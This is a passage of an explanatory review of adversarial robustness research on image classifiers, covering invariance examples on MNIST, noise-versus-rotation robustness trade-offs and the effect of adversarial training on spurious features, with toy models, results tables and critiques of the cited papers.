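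Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who judged it agreed on a new label. The few-pixel method succeeded on 55% of its digits. At an l-infinity limit of 0.3, the automated method succeeded on 21% and handmade changes on 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%, so the automated search missed most of the label changes that the larger limit allows.

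The few-pixel count contains a small error. The paper reports 55 pictures with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without agreement, which adds up to 107 instead of 100. The 2019 version gives the number with a new label as 48 in the text and 55 in the results table. With either number, about half the pictures changed label.

The next step was to compare models with the judges on the pictures whose label had changed. Two of the models had PGD adversarial training. The sparse model uses a Fourier transform to resist changes to a few pixels. ABS (analysis by synthesis) compares a picture with a learned model of each digit, and Binary-ABS rounds the pixels first. An asterisk marks changes outside the limits a defence was designed for.

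| Model | Few pixels changed | l-infinity 0.3 | l-infinity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| PGD, l-infinity limit 0.3 | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Sparse | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |
| PGD, l2 limit 2 | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |

In all three tests, every robust model agreed with people less often than the undefended network did. Binary-ABS has 60% robust accuracy by the usual measure at a perturbation limit of 0.4, but at that limit it agreed with people on only 8% of the relabelled pictures.

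However, the comparison depends on which undefended network is used. In the 2019 paper, the baseline network agreed with people on only 54% of the few-pixel changes, slightly less often than ABS and the l-infinity PGD model. The samples are also small, since the automated attack at 0.3 changed the label of only 21 pictures.

Two other comparisons avoid the first problem by keeping the network the same. Tramèr and colleagues trained one architecture with l-infinity limits from 0 to 0.4 and found that its agreement with people fell as the limit rose. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) measured one MNIST network before and after adversarial training. The network's accuracy under PGD attack rose from 0% to 88.9%, while its agreement with people on the digits that Tramèr's group had altered by hand fell from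 80.0% to 57.9%.

The argument about radii doesn't explain all the results from this series of models. A model trained with a limit of 0.2 has only 6% accuracy under PGD at 0.3, so its robustness ends soon after its training limit. Its excessive invariance extends further, since it agrees with people less often than an undefended model does on pictures altered by 0.3 or more. Even training with limits below 0.1 reduces agreement with people somewhat. Few changes that small turn one digit into another, so something other than mislabelled pictures inside the ball must be contributing.

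### The certified model

One model that Tramèr and colleagues tested is proven to label 87% of the MNIST test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automated examples at that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time. It gave the label that people chose for the altered image 63% of the time, or 60% according to the paper's introduction. On the 50 handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing.

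There is no mistake in the proof. For each certified pair of a digit x and its label y, it establishes that

f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 0.4

The certificate concerns only the network's computation and the label of the unaltered digit, not the true label of x′. Reading the result as 87% accuracy under attack requires assuming that O(x′) = y throughout the ball, and the judges showed that this assumption is false. Where O(x′) differs from y, the certificate proves that the model is wrong, because it guarantees that the model still outputs y.

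The model apparently missed almost every change of label. The automated attack changed the human label of 37% of its pictures, and the model agreed with people on 63%. The handmade changes altered the human label of 88% of pictures, and the model agreed with people on 12%.

### Overly robust features

A model can ignore the difference between a 3 and a 5 and still do well on test data, partly because MNIST contains few borderline digits. Its makers centred and cleaned the images, so a model can give the same answer throughout a large ball around each training digit without contradicting any other training example. But this explains only how a model can fit the training digits. To do well on new ones, it must rely on a feature that predicts the label and survives large perturbations, which Tramèr and colleagues call an overly robust feature. For example, the number of pixels brighter than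 one half is a poor guide to whether a drawing is an 8 in general, but it is fairly informative in MNIST, and a change of 0.4 per pixel does not destroy it.

They work this out in an artificial task with two classes, z = −1 and z = +1:

- x₁ = z/2. The sign of x₁ is the true label, so x₁ is the core feature, the property that determines the correct answer.
- x₂ equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2 and −z otherwise.
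- x₃ to x₍d+2₎ are random numbers with mean z/√d and variance k.

In the real world, the constant k is large. With k = 100, x₂ matches the label 50.5% of the time. Collecting and cleaning a data set removes unusual cases, which the model represents by lowering k to 1 + α for some small α. With α = 0.1, x₂ matches the label 95.5% of the time. It is then a spurious feature, one that correlates with the label in the data without determining it. A few wrong labels in the data stop a classifier from relying on x₁ alone.

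The most accurate classifier for the cleaned data uses all the features, including the last d, which are numerous but each carry very little information. With d = 10,000, these features have means of ±0.01, and shifting every one by a small multiple of 0.01 is enough to outweigh the other features. The shift does not change the true label, so the classifier is excessively sensitive to it.

Suppose an attacker may change each feature by up to 0.99, and a classifier is trained for low robust error at that limit. The core feature, x₁, is worthless here because a change of just over 0.5 reverses its sign. The attacker cannot reverse the sign of the spurious feature, x₂, because it is always −1 or +1. A classifier that uses only x₂ therefore has a robust accuracy of about 95% on the cleaned data. An attacker who reverses the sign of x₁ and leaves x₂ alone changes the true label but not the classifier's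 prediction, and can make the two disagree on every input.

The same example suggests why even a modest limit can do harm. With a limit of 0.3, an attacker can remove 60% of the signal in x₁ but only 30% of the signal in x₂. Adversarial training may therefore shift weight towards x₂ in a classifier that adds up weighted features, although no change of 0.3 can alter the true label. This would fit the results for MNIST models trained with small limits, but nobody has shown that it happened in those models.

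### Augmentation and training on both kinds of example

If x₂ causes the problem, one remedy is to break its link with the label. In the artificial task, drawing x₂ and the later features at random during training leaves x₁ as the only useful feature. For real digits, Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted each training image slightly before adding the worst perturbation they could find. This made high robust accuracy harder to reach when the perturbation limit was large, as expected if part of that accuracy came from ignoring real differences. The resulting models agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained with large limits still did worse than an undefended network.

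Rauter and colleagues tried the more obvious remedy of training on invariance examples. Ten people labelled 500 algorithm-generated examples, and the most common answer became the label. Adding these examples after adversarial training raised agreement with people from 57.9% to 67.0%, but accuracy under PGD attack fell from 88.9% to 52.1%. Including them in adversarial training from the start worked better, giving 71.0% agreement and 79.0% accuracy under attack.

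The labels had to come from humans. When an undefended network was trained further on the algorithm's labels instead, its accuracy on ordinary digits fell to 7.9%. Mixed training eased the trade-off for one small network, but that network still did worse than the adversarially trained network on PGD attacks and worse than the undefended network on altered digits.

### Photographs at the usual limits

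It is easy to make this criticism of MNIST, because a limit of 0.4 is about thirteen times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, and digits are so simple that a few strokes change their meaning. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST partly because no model was robust enough on photographs for the effect to show. They cite earlier findings that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10, and that a pattern of 16/255 can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. Small objects, such as a bird in a landscape or a lesion in a scan, are a particular problem because a small l2 change can cover them up.

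Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, treat changes of 8/255 to CIFAR-10 pictures as preserving the label, changes of 16/255 as sometimes altering it and changes of 32/255 as often altering it. In one example, a frog partly resembles a deer after a change of 16/255, but standard adversarial training still trains the model to answer "frog". When they raised the training limit from 8/255 to 16/255, four existing methods lost between 5 and 16 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered pictures. Some of that loss may be unrelated to mislabelled pictures, since larger changes are harder to train against even when the labels are correct.

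Their own method alternates between two kinds of altered picture. For the first, the attack must keep the picture perceptually close to the original, and the model's prediction must stay the same. For the second, the prediction may move part of the way towards the model's prediction for a more heavily altered version. This improved on earlier methods at both limits. However, the method uses the model's own prediction in place of the oracle, so if the model misclassifies the heavily altered picture, training reinforces the mistake.

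*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, which introduced the top-ranked CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, also tested whether people could still recognise pictures after attacks limited to 8/255. The model got 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures wrong, counting both ordinary errors and those caused by AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these pictures, and the people then labelled the originals. The people were about 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked versions. A picture counted as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 pictures, 7.3% of the whole test set, were invalid. Some showed no clear object. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model.

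If people labeled all the other 7,371 attacked pictures correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%. Removing the invalid pictures raises the model's score from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.5%. All three people were on the research team, so these figures are rough.

The check supports half of the argument about radii, since some balls of radius 8/255 do cross a boundary between labels. But it doesn't show that the model is excessively invariant. AutoAttack searches for pictures that change the model's label, and where most people changed their label in the same way, the model was right and the benchmark counted an error. Excessive invariance would mean that people change their label for a picture and the model doesn't. To find such pictures, researchers would have to search the balls around the 7,371 pictures that the model got right, as Tramèr's group did for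 digits. The paper does show one way the fault could arise. In one example, the weaker attack used in training turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog, and the model was then trained to label it a horse.

Two other recent papers report similar results, though without comparable counts. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) studies a defence that combines predictions from several resolutions of a picture. Attacks on this defence within 8/255 "not infrequently" changed what people saw too. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, picked the attacker's label. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) compares CIFAR-10 attacks on an ordinary and an adversarially trained network. The attack made the adversarially trained network misclassify boats as cars by adding parts that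 look like wheels. Attacks on a more robust network have to alter the content more, so attacks within a fixed limit will more often produce pictures with a doubtful label.

People can usually see that a picture has been altered by 8/255, although many papers assume they can't. In human trials reported in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people identified more than 80% of such pictures as altered, but did poorly when the limit on alterations was small. A visible alteration of this size usually doesn't change which object the picture shows.

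### Invariance far from the original picture

The altered pictures discussed so far all stayed within a limit on the size of the change. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reversed this constraint, requiring the change to exceed some minimum while the model's answer stayed correct. On CIFAR-10, a network kept the original label with nearly 100% confidence even as the pictures turned into coloured noise. A separately trained network recognised only 48.5% of them, and a pilot study with five people also found a large gap. Adversarial training did not prevent this, but the experiment could hardly have shown whether it makes the problem worse, because the attack already succeeded almost every time on ordinary networks. Many of these pictures also belong in the garbage class, which the definition of an invariance example excludes.

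By another measure, robust models are less invariant. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates the dimension of the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. The dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which the images vary. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A network's "cat" set therefore includes an enormous number of images that no person would call a cat. Across 18 networks, the dimension tended to be lower when robust accuracy was higher, but even for the most robust networks it was far above that of real photographs.

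Part of this trend could come from the 90% threshold, which is stricter for robust networks because they typically give correctly labelled test pictures only 60% to 70% confidence. Still, the trend agrees with an earlier result that Tramèr and colleagues cite against a simple reading of their own findings. It showed that pairs of pictures with different true labels and nearly identical outputs are hard to find in robust networks, whereas Jacobsen's group found them easily in ordinary ones. Adversarial training can thus make a network less likely to label noise as a cat, but also more likely to keep the same label when a few strokes turn a 3 into a 5.

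## Resistance to pixel noise against resistance to rotation and translation

If a norm ball around a picture contains pictures of something else, a model that gives the same label throughout the ball must mislabel some of the pictures in it. But the two kinds of robustness can also conflict when no perturbation changes the true label. A classifier recognises a picture from many features, and each kind of perturbation spoils only some of them. If pixel noise spoils every feature that survives rotation, the classifier has no feature it can rely on under both.

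### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied this in an artificial task with two equally likely labels, y = −1 and y = +1. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

- x₀ equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- x₁ to x₍d₎ are random numbers with mean yη and variance 1, where η is small.

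When d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time. The sum of all 10,000 weak features has mean 200y and standard deviation 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.04, an l-infinity limit. Shifting every weak feature by 0.04 against the label moves the mean of their sum to −200y and lowers accuracy to 2.3%. The strong feature x₀ is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.04 cannot reverse its sign, and a classifier that uses only x₀ keeps its accuracy of p.

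An l1 limit of 2, which restricts the total change across all features, has the opposite effect. The attacker can use the whole change to turn x₀ from +1 into −1, which reduces the accuracy of the x₀ classifier from p to 1 − p. The same total change to the weak features only lowers their sum from 200 to 198, and the accuracy of the classifier that uses them stays at 97.6%.

A classifier cannot resist both attacks by combining the features. Consider an input whose strong feature points to +1 and whose weak features point to −1. Its true label could be +1 if an attacker shifted the weak features, or −1 if an attacker reversed the strong one. Any answer is wrong in one of these cases. Tramèr and Boneh use this to prove that the two robust errors average at least 50% for every classifier. They call two kinds of perturbation mutually exclusive if no classifier can do better than guessing on average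 across both.

### Hiding the strong feature

For rotations and translations, Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid, like pixels, and let x₀ vary around y, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in this example. A shift of up to three pixels in each direction can put x₀ in any of 7 × 7 = 49 positions. Moving the weak features makes no difference, because they all have the same distribution.

A classifier that reads x₀ in its usual position is 97.3% accurate under noise of up to 0.04. A classifier that sums the weak features outside those 49 positions is 97.7% accurate under any rotation or shift. However, the second classifier fails under noise, and the first fails under a spatial attack. If the label is +1, the attacker can look for a weak feature near −1, the typical value of x₀ for the other label, and move it to the usual position of x₀. About eleven of the 48 other positions should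 hold a value between −1.5 and −0.5 by chance.

The theorem for this case states that the two robust errors average at least 1/2 minus a term proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of positions. For N = 49, Tramèr and Boneh numerically estimated the minimum average for a single classifier at about 42.5%, even though one classifier can have less than 10% error under noise and another less than 10% under rotation and translation.

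### Training against both

Real networks do far better than that. Tramèr and Boneh made two adversarial versions of each training image, one with l-infinity noise and one with rotation and translation, and trained on whichever had the higher loss. Training on both versions gave similar results. The noise limit was 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 on CIFAR-10, where the usual limit is twice as large. The spatial attacks rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels.

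| Training | MNIST, worse of the two attacks | MNIST, average of the two | CIFAR-10, worse of the two attacks | CIFAR-10, average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Against noise | 0.2% | 45.8% | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| Against rotation and translation | 0.0% | 47.3% | 0.0% | 41.3% |
| Against both | 83.8% | 87.6% | 65.7% | 72.4% |
| Best possible from the specialised scores | 91.4% | 93.0% | 71.0% | 76.8% |

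The last row shows what one network would score if it matched each specialised network on that network's own attack. Across these and other combinations of attacks, training for several at once usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error. Part of the gap in the "worse of the two" columns may not come from a conflict, because the target is calculated as if both attacks succeed on the same pictures. The averages do not depend on this overlap, and they still fall short by 5.4 points on MNIST and 4.4 on CIFAR-10.

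Some evidence suggests that better training could close part of this gap on CIFAR-10. The jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on their training pictures, so they had enough capacity to meet both requirements on those pictures. They lost accuracy only on new ones. Tramèr and Boneh also describe a simple rule that would reach the target average. Rotating a picture leaves black pixels at its edges, so a program could send pictures with such pixels to the spatially trained network and all others to the noise-trained one. This means a function that avoids the trade-off on average exists, although training did not find it.

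That rule would fail against an attacker who rotates a picture and then adds noise, since the spatially trained network has no resistance to noise. Tramèr and Boneh tested such combined attacks under a fixed total budget, so an attacker who uses a fraction β of the permitted rotation and translation may use only a fraction 1 − β of the permitted noise. Accuracy of the jointly trained networks fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Mixing l-infinity with l1 noise on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

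They prove that this difference appears even in linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. The effect of mixing two kinds of noise is a weighted average of their separate effects, so it cannot exceed the larger one. But a small movement can do nearly as much damage as a large one. In the proof, the attacker swaps the strong feature with one other feature. In the example above, this uses 2/49 of the spatial budget and leaves 96% of the noise budget.

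Training against three kinds of pixel noise on MNIST went worse. The best network had 52.4% accuracy under the union of l-infinity, l1 and l2 attacks, compared with a target of 71.8%. One cause was gradient masking, where gradient attacks fail only because the network's gradients are useless to them. Networks trained against l-infinity noise of 0.3 learn filters that respond only to pixels brighter than about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, so those filters have zero gradient. One such network had 78.1% accuracy under an l2 version of PGD but 14.0% under an attack that doesn't use gradients.

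### The cyclic-code construction

Tramèr and Boneh considered the worst rotation for each picture. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, asked whether resistance to noise also conflicts with average accuracy under random rotations and translations, which are closer to what a camera produces. If the strong feature stays in place, rearranging identical weak features has no effect at all, so they needed weak features whose order matters. They built them as follows:

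1. Choose a pattern c of d signs, each +1 or −1, such that shifting the pattern around in a circle gives copies that differ from one another in at least three-eighths of the positions. Such patterns come from the theory of error-correcting codes, where the set of shifted copies is known as a cyclic code.
2. Give the weak feature x₍t₎ the mean 2c₍t₎y/√d and variance 1. The strong feature x₀ equals the label with probability p, as before.
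3. Represent a rotation by shifting the weak features in a circle by a random multiple of m places, leaving x₀ where it is. With m = d/4, the four possible shifts stand for rotations by multiples of 90 degrees around a central pixel x₀.

With d = 10,000, each weak feature has a mean of 0.02 or −0.02. A classifier can multiply each weak feature by its sign in the pattern and add up the results. The sum has a mean of 200y and a standard deviation of 100, which gives 97.7% accuracy. If a shift puts the wrong sign on exactly three-eighths of the features, the mean falls to 50y and accuracy drops to 69.1%. Kamath and colleagues prove a looser limit of 85%. Either figure shows that high accuracy on unshifted inputs doesn't guarantee high accuracy on shifted ones.

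### How much the theorem rules out

Let A be a classifier's accuracy under the worst noise of up to 4/√d per feature, which is 0.04 here, and S its accuracy under random shifts. The theorem of Kamath and colleagues has two parts, one limiting S when A is high and the other limiting A when S is high. Both are rearrangements of one inequality:

S ≤ (1 − A) · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so if A were 99%, S could be at most 19%. A classifier that uses only x₀ is unaffected by the noise and the shifts, so it scores 95% on both measures, which is exactly the limit (19 × 5% = 95%). The theorem therefore rules out near-perfect scores on both measures but allows good scores on both whenever the strong feature is reliable.

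A = 99% is impossible. An attacker can leave an input unchanged, so A is never higher than accuracy on unaltered inputs. The inequality also holds with that accuracy in place of S, and together these facts imply that A cannot exceed p. A model can therefore achieve the highest possible accuracy under noise and the same level of spatial accuracy at once.

In this data, resistance to noise guarantees some resistance to shifts. A change of 0.04 is just large enough to turn a mean of +0.02 into −0.02 or the reverse, so an attacker who adds noise can imitate any shift. S is therefore at least as high as A for every classifier. The paper's supplementary material gives a weaker bound, S ≥ (1 − m/d)A.

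Increasing spatial robustness can still reduce robustness to noise. To score above p on shifted inputs, a classifier has to use the weak features, which noise can reverse. The size of the reduction depends on p. At p = 0.95, the inequality would allow a classifier with perfect spatial accuracy to reach 94.7% accuracy under noise. At p = 0.6, it would limit such a classifier to 33.3%, compared with 60% for a classifier that uses only x₀. The theorem therefore implies a substantial tradeoff only if the data contain no reliable feature that survives noise.

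### Experiments in both directions

Kamath and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. In one series of experiments, they trained on randomly rotated or shifted images, with increasingly wide ranges of rotation or shift. In another, they used adversarial training with increasingly large noise limits. They mostly measured how often a network's answer stayed the same when an image was altered, and they report similar trends for accuracy.

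Training on wider rotations made the networks' predictions more stable under rotation but less stable under pixel noise. This happened with both ordinary convolutional networks and group-equivariant ones, whose layers' outputs change in a corresponding way when the input is rotated. On MNIST, accuracy under PGD attacks with a perturbation limit of 0.3 fell from about 65% without rotated training digits to 20% with rotations of up to 180 degrees. The average distance from an unrotated digit to the nearest altered version that the network classified differently fell from about 5 to below 4.

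The absolute figures need some caution. It is surprising that an ordinary MNIST network kept 65% accuracy at that limit, because Tramèr and Boneh measured 0% for theirs. The attacks or the brightness scales probably differed. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of ordinary networks under attack is already close to zero at 8/255, so the decline shows up only at smaller limits. The experiments in this direction therefore compare networks that are all easy to fool.

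Conversely, adversarial training with larger noise limits made the answers less stable under rotation and translation. But the effect looks milder when measured by accuracy for VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The last column of the table gives accuracy after a random rotation of up to 180 degrees in either direction.

| Training of VGG-16 | Unaltered pictures | PGD attack, limit 8/255 | Random rotation |
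|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 0.1% | 34.0% |
| Random rotations | 85.0% | 0.0% | 83.8% |
| Adversarial | 80.1% | 44.9% | 33.1% |
| Adversarial, then random rotations | 85.5% | 0.0% | 84.0% |
| Random rotations, then adversarial | 81.0% | 45.8% | 33.2% |
| Adversarial, on randomly rotated pictures | 54.6% | 32.8% | 53.7% |
| Curriculum | 65.0% | 36.0% | 61.4% |
| Random rotations, then curriculum | 66.6% | 37.2% | 63.0% |

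For this network and the full range of angles, adversarial training reduced accuracy on rotated pictures by only 0.9 points, from an already poor 34.0% to 33.1%, but reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures by 12.8 points. As a share of accuracy on unaltered pictures, accuracy under rotation rose from 37% to 41%. The conflict between resistance to pixel noise and resistance to rotation is much clearer when engineers want both at once.

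### A curriculum for noise and rotation

Training for the two goals one after the other fails because the second round of training removes the resistance gained in the first. A network trained against noise and then on rotations has 0.0% accuracy under a noise attack, and one trained in the opposite order has 33.2% accuracy under rotation. Training for both goals from the start, by rotating each picture at random and then attacking it with noise, gives a more even result but lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures to 54.6%.

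Kamath and colleagues improved on this with a curriculum, a training schedule that moves from easy examples to hard ones. It starts with rotations of up to 120 degrees and a noise limit of 2/255, then raises these to 150 degrees and 4/255, and finally to 180 degrees and 8/255. Each increase coincides with a cut in the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. The curriculum scored 3.2 points higher under attack, 7.7 higher under rotation and 10.4 higher on unaltered pictures than joint training at full difficulty from the start. Starting from a network already trained on rotations added a little more.

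Most of the schedule's improvement in rotation accuracy came from starting with weaker noise. A variant that raised only the noise limit, with rotations at their full range throughout, reached 33.6% accuracy under attack and 61.1% under rotation. A variant that raised only the rotation range, with the noise limit fixed at 8/255, reached 35.6% and 55.5%.

Replacing VGG-16 with ResNet-18 helped about as much as the curriculum. Joint training at full difficulty, with no curriculum, reached 38.0% under attack and 64.5% under rotation. Since changing either the schedule or the architecture raised both figures, the data alone does not determine the trade-off. Still, the best compromise for VGG-16 was 8.6 points below the best score under attack and 21 points below the best score under rotation.

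### From toy data to photographs

In the toy data, an attack can make inputs with different labels almost indistinguishable. After noise reverses the weak features, or a shift hides the strong one, neither a classifier nor a person could reliably recover the label. People can usually still recognise the object in a photograph after noise or a shift, so the theorems do not prove that the two kinds of robustness must conflict for photographs.

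A moved feature is also easier to find in a photograph than in Tramèr and Boneh's data, where the strong feature is a single number that looks like all the others once it leaves its usual place. A wheel is still recognisable after moving three pixels to the left, and convolutional networks apply the same filters across the whole picture.

Whether a network trained on photographs faces the same conflict depends on the features it has learned. Tramèr and Boneh write that their distributions are much simpler than real data and need not be evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable. They hypothesize that networks pick up superficial statistics that resemble the toy features in some respects. This would explain why the conflict appears in experiments and why better training reduces it.

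### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments suggest that the conflict is lopsided, with training against noise carrying over to small distortions far better than the reverse. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) tests networks against l-infinity noise and against StAdv, an attack that distorts a picture by moving its pixels slightly. A network trained against l-infinity noise had 58.4% accuracy under noise and 43.5% under StAdv. A network trained against StAdv had 69.8% accuracy under StAdv but only 1.5% under noise.

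In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with 21 attacks on CIFAR-10, including several that warp the picture. They took a network already trained against l-infinity noise, trained it briefly against one attack at a time and measured its accuracy under the others. Training against norm-bounded noise improved resistance to most of the semantic attacks, while training against most semantic attacks reduced resistance to noise. The starting point may exaggerate this difference, because the network already resisted noise and had never trained against the semantic attacks. When they trained on a mixture of attacks instead, accuracy under noise fell slightly but steadily as they added more kinds of semantic attack.

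In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) built networks with layers that are equivariant to rotation and changes of scale. Without adversarial training, these networks resisted FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) and PGD better than standard networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Kamath and colleagues' equivariant networks lost resistance to noise as they trained on wider rotations, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because building a symmetry into the layers may have a different effect from teaching it through rotated examples. The theory is less convincing than the measurements. Its main theorem shows that the gradient has the same size at every rotated copy of a picture, which makes a network equally sensitive at every angle but not necessarily less sensitive. The experiments also lack AutoAttack's gradient-free test, which could expose masked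 gradients.

The same kind of conflict occurs between noise and colour. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) compared methods of joint training on CIFAR-100. One kept 25.5% accuracy under l-infinity noise but only 2.9% under an attack that shifts colours across the whole picture, while another scored 4.7% and 30.3%. Their own method, which sends each picture to a part of the network specialised in the suspected type of attack, reached 13.6% and 37.4%. These results are more even, but accuracy under noise is still about half the first method's.

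They explain the conflict through the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. For small changes, the harm that noise can do is proportional to the length of this gradient. A model that resists colour changes must have a gradient with no component along the directions in which colours vary. Suppose that telling the classes apart requires a slope of at least 1 along some unit vector u, which has a component of 0.8 along a colour direction and 0.6 at right angles to it. The shortest gradient with this slope points along u and has length 1. A gradient with no colour component must get the whole slope from the 0.6, so it needs a length of 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67, and small l2 noise can do two-thirds more harm. The argument applies only to small changes and assumes that the required slope stays the same, but training might find another direction that separates the classes without involving colour.

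Xie and colleagues tested small networks on pictures no larger than 64 by 64 pixels, and the experiments with 21 attacks and with equivariant layers used 32-by-32 pictures. It is still unknown whether the conflict is as strong in much larger models, which learn from more varied pictures and so have a better chance of learning features that stay stable under both noise and rotation.

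## What adversarial training does when the scene changes naturally

Adversarial training can make a model cope worse with natural distribution shifts, which are differences between training and test data that arise without an attacker, by increasing its reliance on spurious features. For example, a classifier that recognizes cows partly by the grass around them loses a clue when a cow is photographed on a beach. Grass is a spurious feature because it does not make an animal a cow. Rotating a photograph of a cow in a meadow does not remove this clue, since the grass stays in the picture. Adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features because an attacker with a limited budget does less damage to a model that uses many features, and each spurious feature is one more for the attacker to change.

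### Spreading the attacker's budget

The effect already appears in linear regression, where Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, worked it out exactly. Let X be a list of features and Y the number to predict:

Y = ⟨X, θ*⟩ + W

Here ⟨X, θ*⟩ is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight in θ*, and W is random noise. The features and the noise follow normal distributions. Spurious features correlate with the core features but have a weight of zero in θ*, so they add no information beyond what the core features give.

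An attacker adds a change δ, of size at most ε in a chosen lp norm, to the features. A model with weights θ then has the adversarial loss

L(θ) = E [ max over δ of (Y − ⟨X + δ, θ⟩)² ]

Whatever the sign of the model's error, the attacker can increase its absolute size by ε‖θ‖q, where ‖θ‖q measures the size of the weights. Averaging over normally distributed errors gives

L(θ) = c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖q)²

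where σ² is the mean squared error without an attack, c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.36. With ε = 0, the formula reduces to σ². Ordinary training minimises σ² alone, so it arrives at θ* and ignores the spurious features. Adversarial training also favours small weights, and the attacker's norm determines what counts as small, through the rule 1/p + 1/q = 1:

- For an l1 attack, ‖θ‖q is the largest single weight.
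- For an l2 attack, it is the Euclidean length of the list of weights.
- For an l-infinity attack, it is the sum of the absolute weights.

Suppose there is one core feature with variance 1, and Y equals that feature plus noise with standard deviation 0.1. A spurious feature, also with variance 1, has a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature. The table shows the loss of two models for ε = 0.5.

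| Attack | All weight on the core feature | Half the weight on each feature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.035 |
| l1 | 0.340 | 0.172 |
| l2 | 0.340 | 0.266 |
| l-infinity | 0.340 | 0.434 |
| l-infinity, spurious feature three times as large | 0.340 | 0.246 |

Under l1 and l2 attacks, the model that uses the spurious feature has the lower loss because the attacker has to divide a fixed budget between two features. An l-infinity attacker can change both features by 0.5 at once, so the second feature offers no protection. The last row is different because a feature three times as large needs only a third of the weight to contribute the same amount, so changing it by 0.5 has a third of the effect.

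Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. They measured a model's reliance on spurious features as the share of the squared weights that fell on those features. This reliance rose with the attacker's budget under l1 and l2 attacks, but under l-infinity attacks it rose only when they scaled the spurious features up. Under l1 attacks with a large budget, it levelled off at the fraction of features that are spurious, because the best defence against an l1 attacker is to make all the weights equal. When they then disturbed the correlation between core and spurious features, loss increased more for models that used both kinds of feature than for models restricted to core features.

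The theory treats core and spurious features as separate parts of the input. This suits an object in front of a background, but not a property such as colour, which can be core and spurious at once. The theory also describes the lowest possible expected loss, not what a network learns from a limited number of examples.

### Twenty ImageNet models

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers to see whether real networks behave this way. Ten were ResNet-18s and ten were the larger ResNet-50s, with one of each for each of five l2 limits, from 0.25 to 5, and five l-infinity limits, from 0.5/255 to 8/255. An l2 change of 5, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each value by about 3.3/255.

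One of the tests used ObjectNet, whose makers asked people to photograph household objects at home with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, from 75.8% to 56.1% for the ResNet-50 with the largest l2 limit, so Moayeri and colleagues divided each model's ObjectNet accuracy by its ImageNet accuracy. This ratio was lower for the adversarially trained models than for ordinary ones. When they replaced ObjectNet with ImageNet-C, whose noise and blur affect object and background alike, the ratio stayed roughly constant.

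This comparison suggests that a general loss of accuracy does not fully explain the results, but it does not isolate the effect of backgrounds, because ObjectNet also changes rotation and viewpoint, and adversarial training by itself can reduce resistance to rotation. Dividing by ImageNet accuracy may not fully correct for a model being weaker overall, since a weak ordinary model might also keep a smaller share of its accuracy on ObjectNet. A stricter control would match each robust model with an ordinary one of equal ImageNet accuracy. For example, the ResNet-50 trained with an l-infinity limit of 4/255, which scores 63.9% on ImageNet, could be paired with an ordinary ShuffleNet, a small network designed for phones, which scores 64.3%.

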